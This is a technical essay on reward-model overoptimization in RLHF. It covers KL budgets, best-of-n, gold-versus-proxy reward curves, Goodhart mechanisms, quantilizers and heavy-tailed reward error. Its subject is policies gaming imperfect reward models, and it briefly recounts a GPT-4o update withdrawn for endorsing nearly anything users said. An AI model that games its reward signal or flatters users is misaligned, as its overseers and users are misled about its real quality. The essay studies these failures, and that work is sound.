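# Reward-model overoptimization curves and whether the best KL budget tracks proxy quality

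## Reward models, KL divergence and overoptimization

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when training a language model to score higher with an imperfect automatic judge starts to make its answers worse. The judge is usually a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers rely on it because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. The score being optimized is called the proxy reward, and experiments use a second score, the gold reward, to stand for true quality. Both rise early in optimization, but later the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and often falls. Researchers plot the two rewards against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

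### From comparisons to a proxy reward

People are bad at giving a piece of text a consistent absolute mark. After early trials in which labellers struggled with this, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked them to pick the best of four responses instead. Most later work uses pairs: a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to a numerical score r. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it reads, slightly abbreviated:

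P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these chances.

To train the reward model, developers take a language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the network to maximise the probability the formula gives to the observed labels. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the loss is largest when the network scores the rejected output far above the preferred one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models this way on up to 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of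 the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such data learns from noisy labels, and only from the kinds of summary included in the comparisons.

The next step is to optimize a policy, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The initial policy, π₀, is the model before optimization. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling does not change the parameters. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

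### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence of an optimized policy π from the initial policy is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Researchers then average it over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, starts at 50% each, and moves to 90% yes. Its KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If it always answers yes, the KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats, and it can go no higher.

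Real responses are long, so a policy can move much further from π₀. Suppose a policy samples from π₀ until a response lands in some chosen set, then returns that response. Its KL from π₀ is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under π₀, so ten nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 22,000. Many plots use d, the square root of KL, on the horizontal axis.

In reinforcement learning the usual way to hold the distance down is a penalty. Training maximizes the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL, where λ is the KL coefficient (many papers write β for it). This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give along with its derivation:

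π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the initial policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its proxy reward over λ. To see why, call the reweighted policy q. The penalized objective then equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL is never negative and is zero only when π = q, so the maximum is at π = q. Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because it sums over every possible response, so we need reinforcement learning, which only approximates the solution.

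The calculation is easy in an example with three responses: a vague answer A, an accurate answer B and a long, padded answer C. Their initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The proxy, which has learned to favor length, scores them 0, 1 and 2. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.3.

| λ | Probability of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial policy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
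| 2 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 0.30 |

The proxy reward increases from each row of the table to the next, while the gold reward peaks near λ = 1 and ends below its starting value. The best KL budget for this proxy, K*, is therefore about 0.32 nats. If the proxy had ranked B first, C second and A last, the gold reward would have risen all the way to 1, with no earlier peak at which to stop.

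### Coefficient, budget and the KL actually reached

The coefficient λ, set before training, is the penalty per nat of KL. A KL budget K is a limit on the KL itself. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drops the penalty and maximizes proxy reward subject to an average KL of at most K. The KL reached is measured on the finished policy. In the three-response example, each λ leads to exactly one KL, so setting λ is equivalent to setting K.

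Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted the coefficient λ during training, by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, trying initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. The team then discarded every run that finished at a KL above 20 because, in their experience, larger values came with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

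In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, and KL grew as training went on. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL reached, so a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Either way, readers can infer little about how far a policy moved from the penalty coefficient λ alone, especially since the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

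### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no coefficient, only n, and there is a standard formula for the resulting KL:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed. For the highest of n draws, u has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

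The formula gives a KL of 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Because KL grows so slowly with n, best-of-n is a poor way to move far from the initial policy. In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that reinforcement learning could typically go around 10 nats, in settings such as summarization, before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the best KL budget is specific to the optimizer as well as the proxy.

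Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL, which can be far lower. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and its KL stays under log 2 however large n gets, while the formula already gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The derivation above fails there because the same response appears repeatedly among the n draws. They also proved that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. If δ is one in a hundred million, the formula is off by no more than 0.02 nats at n = 1,000. Long free-form answers will usually have a δ that small, unlike one-word answers, so the formula is probably accurate enough for most published best-of-n curves.

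### Gold rewards and the typical curve

The first curves of this kind used human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarization policies against one reward model, with different KL coefficients, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, with people liking the higher-scoring summaries less.

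Measuring such a curve precisely with human labels is very expensive, because neighbouring points differ little, each point needs many labels, and comparing proxies requires a whole curve for each. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies alone and scored the results with both models. Since scoring a response with the gold model takes little compute, the true curve can be measured at every KL. The design is still in use, for example by Aouad and colleagues, whose gold model has 70 billion parameters.

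The results look much like the table above, with more points. The proxy reward rises steadily with distance. The gold reward also rises at first, but more slowly, then flattens, peaks and declines. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gold reward curve. Overoptimization in the strict sense is the stretch after the peak, where more optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

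The experiment uses a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out any gap between what labellers reward and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy could track a gold model better than it would track humans. The human curve from 2020 offers some reassurance that the rise and fall is not just a product of the synthetic design, but it does not offer the same reassurance about the exact position of the peak.

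Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on learning from human feedback that an overoptimized model does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model began endorsing nearly anything users told it. A reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards, and the offline tests had looked good.

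### Noise and extrapolation

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, and two of them matter most for these curves.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error, the responses with the highest proxy scores tend to have both higher quality and favorable errors. When quality and error are normally distributed, the average share of a proxy gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a four-point gain on the proxy brings an average gain of two points in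 gold reward. As Gao and colleagues note, this mechanism alone predicts that gold reward lags behind the proxy but keeps rising with further optimization.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. Longer answers may have been better among the responses in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. An optimized policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Gao and colleagues expect extremal error to be mainly responsible for the decline in their gold curves. This is an interpretation, since they did not test it separately, and their argument does not rule out that the decline comes from noise that is less well behaved than the normal distribution.

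If overoptimization happens because the proxy reward extrapolates poorly, a better proxy should stay accurate further from the initial policy, and true reward should peak at a larger KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues address a version of this by asking how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. More generally, does the best KL budget grow as the proxy improves? If it does, is that good evidence that KL needs a limit because learned rewards become unreliable away from the initial policy, and not because changing behaviour takes computation?

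## Two reasons to limit KL and what each predicts

Two separate lines of research arrive at a limit on KL. Under the computation rationale, from work on decision-making with limited resources, KL measures the computation needed to change behaviour, and beyond some point the improvement is no longer worth the computation. Under the proxy-reliability rationale, from work on AI safety and on training from human feedback, KL limits how far developers trust the proxy, because they have evidence of its accuracy only for responses like those in its training data, which mostly resemble the initial policy's. Both rationales lead to the same penalized objective, so we can't tell from the equation alone which one matters, but they predict different effects when the proxy, the optimizer or the scarcity of computation changes.

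### KL as the price of computation

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model a decision-maker whose default behaviour takes no effort but who must spend effort to change it. Their opening example is an antelope that would be caught if it considered every escape path before fleeing. They assume that the effort needed to narrow the options to a given set depends only on the set's probability under the default, that rarer sets take more effort, and that narrowing in two steps takes the sum of the effort for each step. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions, so the effort is proportional to −log p, where p is the set's probability. Narrowing to a set with probability 1/1,000 takes three times as much effort as narrowing to one with probability 1/10.

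When the decision-maker shifts probabilities between options instead of picking a set, the penalty becomes the KL of the new behaviour from the default. The decision-maker then maximizes expected utility minus λ times this KL. Replacing utility with proxy reward gives the penalized objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

KL can also be understood in terms of sampling. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that draws options at random from its default behaviour until one lands in a target set. If the set has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, so the KL, −log p, is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Three nats correspond to about 20 draws.

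The same holds, as a lower bound, for the exponentially reweighted policy that solves the penalized problem. Rejection sampling can sample from that policy exactly. It draws a response y from the initial policy, keeps it with probability exp[(r(y) − r_max)/λ], where r_max is the highest possible score, and otherwise draws again. The average number of draws equals the largest factor by which the new policy raises any response's probability. KL is the average logarithm of these factors over the new policy's responses, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest factor, so reaching K nats takes at least e^K draws on average. In the three-response example with λ = 0.5, the KL is 0.92 nats and e^0.92 is 2.5, while rejection sampling needs 4.0 draws on average. The number of samples best-of-n needs also grows exponentially with KL. For large n, the standard formula gives n ≈ e^(K+1), so reaching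 8 nats takes about 8,100 samples.

Ortega and Braun illustrate the stopping rule with an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, most of them near 5. The decision-maker draws with replacement and keeps the highest number seen. Each extra draw raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, it is best to stop after about 35 draws, when one more would raise the expected maximum by only 0.02. That corresponds to a KL of at most 2.6 nats by the best-of-n formula. The penalty is the only reason to stop, because the numbers on the balls are perfectly accurate and more draws would keep raising the expected maximum.

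An agent that first worked out the ideal number of draws would face a harder problem than the one it started with, which creates a regress. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent searches until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits, and that the trade-off describes what an observer sees. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) explicitly models this external limit on computational resources as an upper bound on KL, which then determines the coefficient. This bound is a KL budget in the sense used here.

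Ortega and Braun left for future work the question of how nats relate to an algorithm's running time and memory. For language models the link looks weak. The theory assumes that every nat takes the same amount of resources, but the computation needed for sampling grows exponentially with K. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, by contrast, Gao and colleagues observed that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training compute grew only about as fast as √K. After training, the optimized policy needs no more computation per token than the initial policy did, however far it has moved.

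### KL as a limit on trust

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer formalizes the proxy-reliability rationale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. This is meant to address the worry that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. For example, an agent designed only to make money on the stock market might crash the market in the process.

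A quantilizer gives each action at most 1/q times its base probability. So if the utility function omits some kind of harm, the average amount of that harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's average. Choosing from the top 10% can increase it at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the initial policy is disastrous, and the proxy mistakenly gives it the top score. A pure maximizer would produce it every time it was available, while the top-1% quantilizer would produce it at most once in 100 responses. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster is.

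The KL of this policy from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. With K nats, overlooked harm can grow by up to a factor of e^K. The compute in the sampling argument grows by the same factor, since an agent needs 1/q draws on average to land in the top fraction q.

Limiting KL gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does, because KL restricts the average change in log-probability, not the largest. A policy with a small KL can still make a few very rare responses far more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make a KL limit fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer still depends on a decent base distribution, and Taylor showed that it behaves poorly in repeated games. Two successive choices from the top 10% can increase harm a hundredfold.

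Papers on training from human feedback justify their KL penalties in similar terms, but without the formal guarantee. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy close to the range where the reward model was valid, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that without the penalty, a policy might drift into high-scoring gibberish. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the consequences of reward-model error, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces it as a guard against exploiting such errors. None of these passages gives computation as a reason.

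Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) remarked that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood" and proposed that training with it approximates Bayesian inference. These stated purposes are weak evidence of what the penalty does, because they describe what developers hoped it would do. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting it did little more than stop training early.

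### Why the formula cannot settle it

The two rationales lead to the same objective. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) takes the objective from the literature on decision-making with limited computation and shows that it is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts an amount from the payoff of each option. The adversary incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with the amount subtracted and in proportion to the option's initial probability, so it incurs little penalty for attacking an option that the initial policy rarely chose.

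The adversary's optimal penalty on a response is λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a constant. In the three-response example with λ = 1, the constant is zero. The probability of the padded answer C rose from 0.20 to 0.53, so the adversary subtracts 0.97 from its score of 2. The probability of the accurate answer B barely changed, so its score stays at about 1. The vague answer A lost probability, so the adversary adds 1.03 to its score of 0. All three have a net score of 1.03, so the agent gains nothing by shifting its probabilities further.

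On this reading, the penalty is the agent's estimate of how much the proxy might overrate a response. The estimate is crude because it depends only on how far the probability has moved. In this example the proxy overrates C by 1.7 points, but the adversary would have penalized C just as much if its gold reward had been 2. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) makes a similar point about Bayesian statistics, where the same mathematical expression appears with a different meaning.

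### A Gaussian model with both noise and cost

A simple statistical model shows how far the predictions overlap. Suppose the true value of the initial policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy score is the true value plus independent, mean-zero normal noise. If ρ is the correlation between the true value and the proxy score, then the proxy score has standard deviation 1/ρ, and responses with proxy score u have an average true value of ρ²u.

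Now maximize the average proxy score within a KL budget of K. The solution is the exponentially reweighted policy, and exponential reweighting of a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its spread. A shift of s standard deviations has a KL of s²/2, so K nats buy a shift of √(2K) standard deviations. The proxy score rises by √(2K)/ρ, and a fraction ρ² of that is real:

true gain = ρ² × √(2K)/ρ = ρ√(2K)

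At a KL budget of K = 8 nats, the policy raises the mean proxy reward by four standard deviations. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is ρ = 0.9, the true gain is 3.6. If ρ = 0.5, the true gain is only 2.0, although the proxy gain is 8. Neither true-reward curve has a peak, as expected from regressional Goodhart with normal noise, so no finite budget K* maximizes true reward.

Add a price of c per nat, in units of true value. An agent that knows ρ maximizes ρ√(2K) − cK. One more nat brings a gain of ρ/√(2K), which falls to c at

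K = ρ²/(2c²)

With c = 0.1, the agent stops at 40.5 nats for the better proxy and 12.5 for the worse one. This agent can multiply every score by ρ² to get the expected true value, after which the proxy's unreliability gives it no further reason to limit KL. It still chooses a larger budget when the proxy improves, because each nat adds more expected true value. So a budget that grows with proxy quality is consistent with the computation-cost rationale.

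An agent that takes the raw scores at face value maximizes √(2K)/ρ − cK and stops at K = 1/(2ρ²c²), which is about 62 nats for the better proxy and 200 for the worse. It allows more KL for the worse proxy because noise spreads the scores out and makes the top ones look more valuable than they are. This result depends on the scale of the scores, which developers often change. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, normalized their reward model to have variance 1 on the initial policy's samples. In the Gaussian model, an agent with a normalized score stops at 1/(2c²), or 50 nats, whatever the proxy's quality.

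| How the agent treats the proxy | KL at ρ = 0.9 | KL at ρ = 0.5 | True gain minus cost at ρ = 0.9 | True gain minus cost at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows ρ and corrects for it | 40.5 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Normalizes scores to variance 1 | 50 | 50 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Trusts the raw scores | 62 | 200 | 3.8 | −10 |

These differences hardly matter when the proxy is good, but when it is poor, the agent that treats the raw scores as accurate incurs a penalty of 20 for a true gain of 10.

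This result depends heavily on the compute penalty being constant per nat. If the agent uses best-of-n with a penalty of 0.001 per sample instead, and knows ρ, it should draw about 290 samples with the better proxy and 170 with the worse, or 4.7 and 4.1 nats. The budget still grows with proxy quality, but only by about half a nat. If the penalty grows as √K, as Gao and colleagues' runs suggest for reinforcement learning, it grows at the same rate as the gain, and an agent that knows ρ should either not optimize at all or optimize without limit. The compute rationale therefore makes a definite prediction only when someone specifies the penalty.

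### Five tests

A chosen KL budget may reflect the computation required as well as proxy error, so this section distinguishes two quantities. K* is the KL at which gold reward peaks, with nothing deducted for computation. The stopping point is the KL at which gold reward is highest after deducting for computation. If computation is the only reason to limit KL, there is a stopping point but no K*, so "the budget" in the computation-cost column below means the stopping point.

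| Test | Prediction from proxy reliability | Prediction from computation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make computation free: does gold reward still fall at high KL? | Yes, beyond K* | No, it keeps rising or levels off |
| Improve only the proxy: does the budget move? | K* grows | It may grow, stay or shrink, depending on how the agent treats the scores |
| Change only the optimizer: does the budget move? | K* stays put, if KL is a good measure of distance from familiar responses | The budget is larger for the optimizer with cheaper nats |
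| Make the proxy exact: is a limit still needed? | No | Yes, for as long as computation costs something |
| Handle proxy error some other way: can the KL limit be looser? | Yes | No, unless the change also makes the proxy more informative or computation cheaper |

Gold-reward curves usually show what happens when computation is free, because researchers plot gold reward without subtracting anything for the computation used in sampling or training. Gao and colleagues' fitted formula for best-of-n is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of KL. Deducting c per nat for computation subtracts cd², which gives d[α − (β + c)d]. The new curve has the same shape with a larger β, so someone who saw only the net benefit could not distinguish an unreliable proxy from an optimizer that uses a lot of computation. If gold reward falls with nothing deducted, computation can't be the cause. An unreliable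 proxy could be responsible, but so could an unstable training run that damages the model's writing.

Testing a better proxy helps to rule out that explanation. If the peak moves to a larger KL while the initial policy, prompts, optimizer and gold model stay the same, then the proxy's errors probably determine where the peak is. Researchers need to compare whole curves, because a better reward model may also give more spread-out scores, which would make the policy end at a larger KL for the same λ.

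When the optimizer changes, the proxy-reliability prediction is only as good as KL is as a measure of how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour a great deal. Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n in their experiments, as computation cost predicts, since it needs less computation per nat. But their curves don't subtract that cost, so it can't explain the difference, which counts against KL as a universal measure of distance. A purer test of the cost rationale would change only the price of computing. In the Gaussian model, halving the price per nat quadruples the stopping point, and K* should not move.

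With an exact proxy (ρ = 1) and c = 0.1, an agent in the Gaussian model still stops at 50 nats. The difficulty for the proxy-reliability rationale is finding a reward that is exact about everything people want. Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward, the score from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews, but kept a KL constraint because they expected that a policy optimized for positive sentiment alone would write incoherent text. The reward measured that classifier's sentiment score exactly, but they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A limit could also remain useful for keeping outputs varied, a benefit that belongs to neither rationale.

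Developers can also handle proxy error by updating the proxy as the policy changes, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their online runs by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model and also weakens the KL constraint by measuring KL from the previous round's policy. If proxy error is what makes a limit necessary, these methods should let a policy move further before gold reward falls. Developers' choice of larger KL budgets would be weaker evidence for this explanation, because a corrected proxy is also more informative, and an agent that limits KL to save computation would also choose a larger budget for a more informative proxy.

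Both reasons can apply to the same system. In the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1, gold reward peaks at 25 nats. If we deduct 0.1 from the reward for the computation behind each nat, the best stopping point is 6.25 nats, far from the region where the proxy fails. If the deduction is close to zero, the stopping point moves close to 25 nats and proxy error becomes the binding limit. A service that picks the best of 16 samples uses at most 1.8 nats, and the computation needed to draw more samples probably explains that limit better than concern about reward-model error does.

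## What theory says about proxy error and the best KL budget

Whether a best KL budget exists at all depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Some very noisy proxies never produce a peak in gold reward, and some fairly accurate ones do. For the exponentially reweighted policy there is an exact condition, which Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a study of robots that plan with learned rewards. As λ falls and the policy moves away from its starting point, gold reward rises for exactly as long as gold and proxy reward are positively correlated among the optimized policy's own responses. Combining two of their formulas gives

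gain in gold reward per nat = λ × Cov(gold, proxy) / Var(proxy),

with both terms measured under the current policy. The proxy reward itself gains λ per nat, so the fraction is the share of the latest proxy gain that is real.

In the three-response example, the covariance is 0.17 under the initial policy, almost zero at λ = 1 and −0.07 at λ = 0.5, so gold reward peaks near λ = 1. By then the vague answer A is rare, so the proxy mostly affects the balance between B and C, which it ranks in the wrong order.

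### Noise that never produces a peak

For regressional Goodhart, Gao and colleagues give an exact formula. If the proxy is X + Z, with gold reward X and independent noise Z both normally distributed, responses with proxy score s have an average gold reward of

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

The formula also holds approximately if Z is not normal but always stays within a small distance of its mean. Under the formula, expected gold reward rises linearly with proxy score. Best-of-n and exponential reweighting both favor responses by proxy score alone, so they don't change the average gold reward at each score, and gold reward keeps rising as they push scores up.

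Gao and colleagues use the identity to interpret their fitted curves. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the gap between its slope and α to selection for noise. The identity can't explain β, because the line it predicts never bends down.

The result extends beyond normal distributions. Exponential reweighting multiplies a response's probability by exp[(X + Z)/λ], which is exp(X/λ) times exp(Z/λ). If quality X and noise Z were independent before reweighting, they remain independent afterwards, and the distribution of quality at a given λ is the same as under a perfect proxy. The noise uses up KL without raising or lowering quality. This fits a theorem by Kwa and colleagues, who showed that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

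### Heavy-tailed error

The argument fails when the average of exp(Z/λ) is infinite. This happens for every λ if the noise has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Financial returns are a familiar example. Extreme values are still rare, but not rare enough for a KL constraint to prevent the policy from favoring them.

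Kwa and colleagues prove this with a construction. They choose a high threshold t and a target gain c, then raise the total probability of responses with proxy reward above t to c/t. They scale all of these responses up by the same factor and scale the others down so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The favored responses each score more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average proxy reward. If their original total probability was p, the KL is about (c/t) × log[(c/t)/p]. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain stays at roughly c or more.

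Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability of responses above t from one in a billion to 1%. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, and its KL is only 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the KL falls to 0.0003 nats for the same minimum gain. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, the policy with t = 1,000 would have a KL of 9.9 nats.

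These policies barely improve true value, and shrinking the KL budget doesn't rule them out, since they exist within every budget above zero. This weakens the proxy-reliability rationale, which assumes that a policy with a small KL mostly produces familiar responses. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value is light-tailed under the initial policy, a policy with a KL near zero must have nearly the same average true value as the initial policy. Neither theorem requires error and true value to be independent.

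Training might never find these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies are one family among many with a high penalized reward, and think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. But they prove a similar result for a simpler optimizer that picks at random among responses with proxy reward above t. If the noise is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its initial level as t increases. Independent noise can therefore produce a peak, but under this kind of selection it can't push the average below its starting level, because a response with higher true value needs less noise to exceed t.

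In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. OpenAssistant's scores on random strings looked close to normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and would gain about 0.02 in average reward.

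So heavy tails probably weren't a problem for these two models. But the tests measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

### Error that depends on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, gold reward should not fall, but it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so that the responses a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. This explanation fits the extremal account of the decline. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

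Dependence between the proxy's error and true value can do damage even when the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores responses exactly if their true value is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to those in between. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive noise. Average true value is about 0.9 among responses that score 2 and only 0.3 among those that score 4. The limit at extreme scores is 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy responses those with a true value near 1 need the least noise to reach a given score. Their conclusion that true value no longer grows without limit still holds.

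### The posterior-mean objection

So far the optimizer has taken the proxy's scores at face value. A careful Bayesian would adjust them for error, and arguably wouldn't need a KL limit. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this problem in decision analysis, where a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. For three options that are all worth zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

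Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The steps, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, are to put a prior distribution on the true values, model the accuracy of the estimates, use the estimates to update the prior, and rank the options by posterior mean.

For a language model, let m(y) be the expected gold reward of response y given everything the developer knows, including the proxy's score and its past mistakes. A policy's expected gold reward is the average of m(y) over its responses, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest m(y), whatever its KL. In the three-response example, a developer who knew how much the proxy overrates padded answers would always choose B. That policy has a KL of 1.20 nats, almost four times the best budget for the raw proxy, and its gold reward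 is 1 instead of 0.45. A KL limit therefore seems to compensate for proxy scores that haven't been properly interpreted.

I think the objection is correct about an ideal agent, but it asks a lot of a real one.

To correct the proxy's scores, the developer has to know which responses it scores less reliably. If the developer assumes normal noise with the same variance for every response, as in the Gaussian model, the posterior mean is a rescaled score and the ranking doesn't change. If that assumption is false, the ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy's noise has standard deviation 1 on familiar responses and 3 on unfamiliar ones. A familiar response that scores 3 has a posterior mean of 1.5, while an unfamiliar one that scores 6 has a posterior mean of only 0.6. A developer who assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both estimates the unfamiliar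 response's value as 3 and chooses it. Optimizing harder against the proxy produces more of these overestimated responses.

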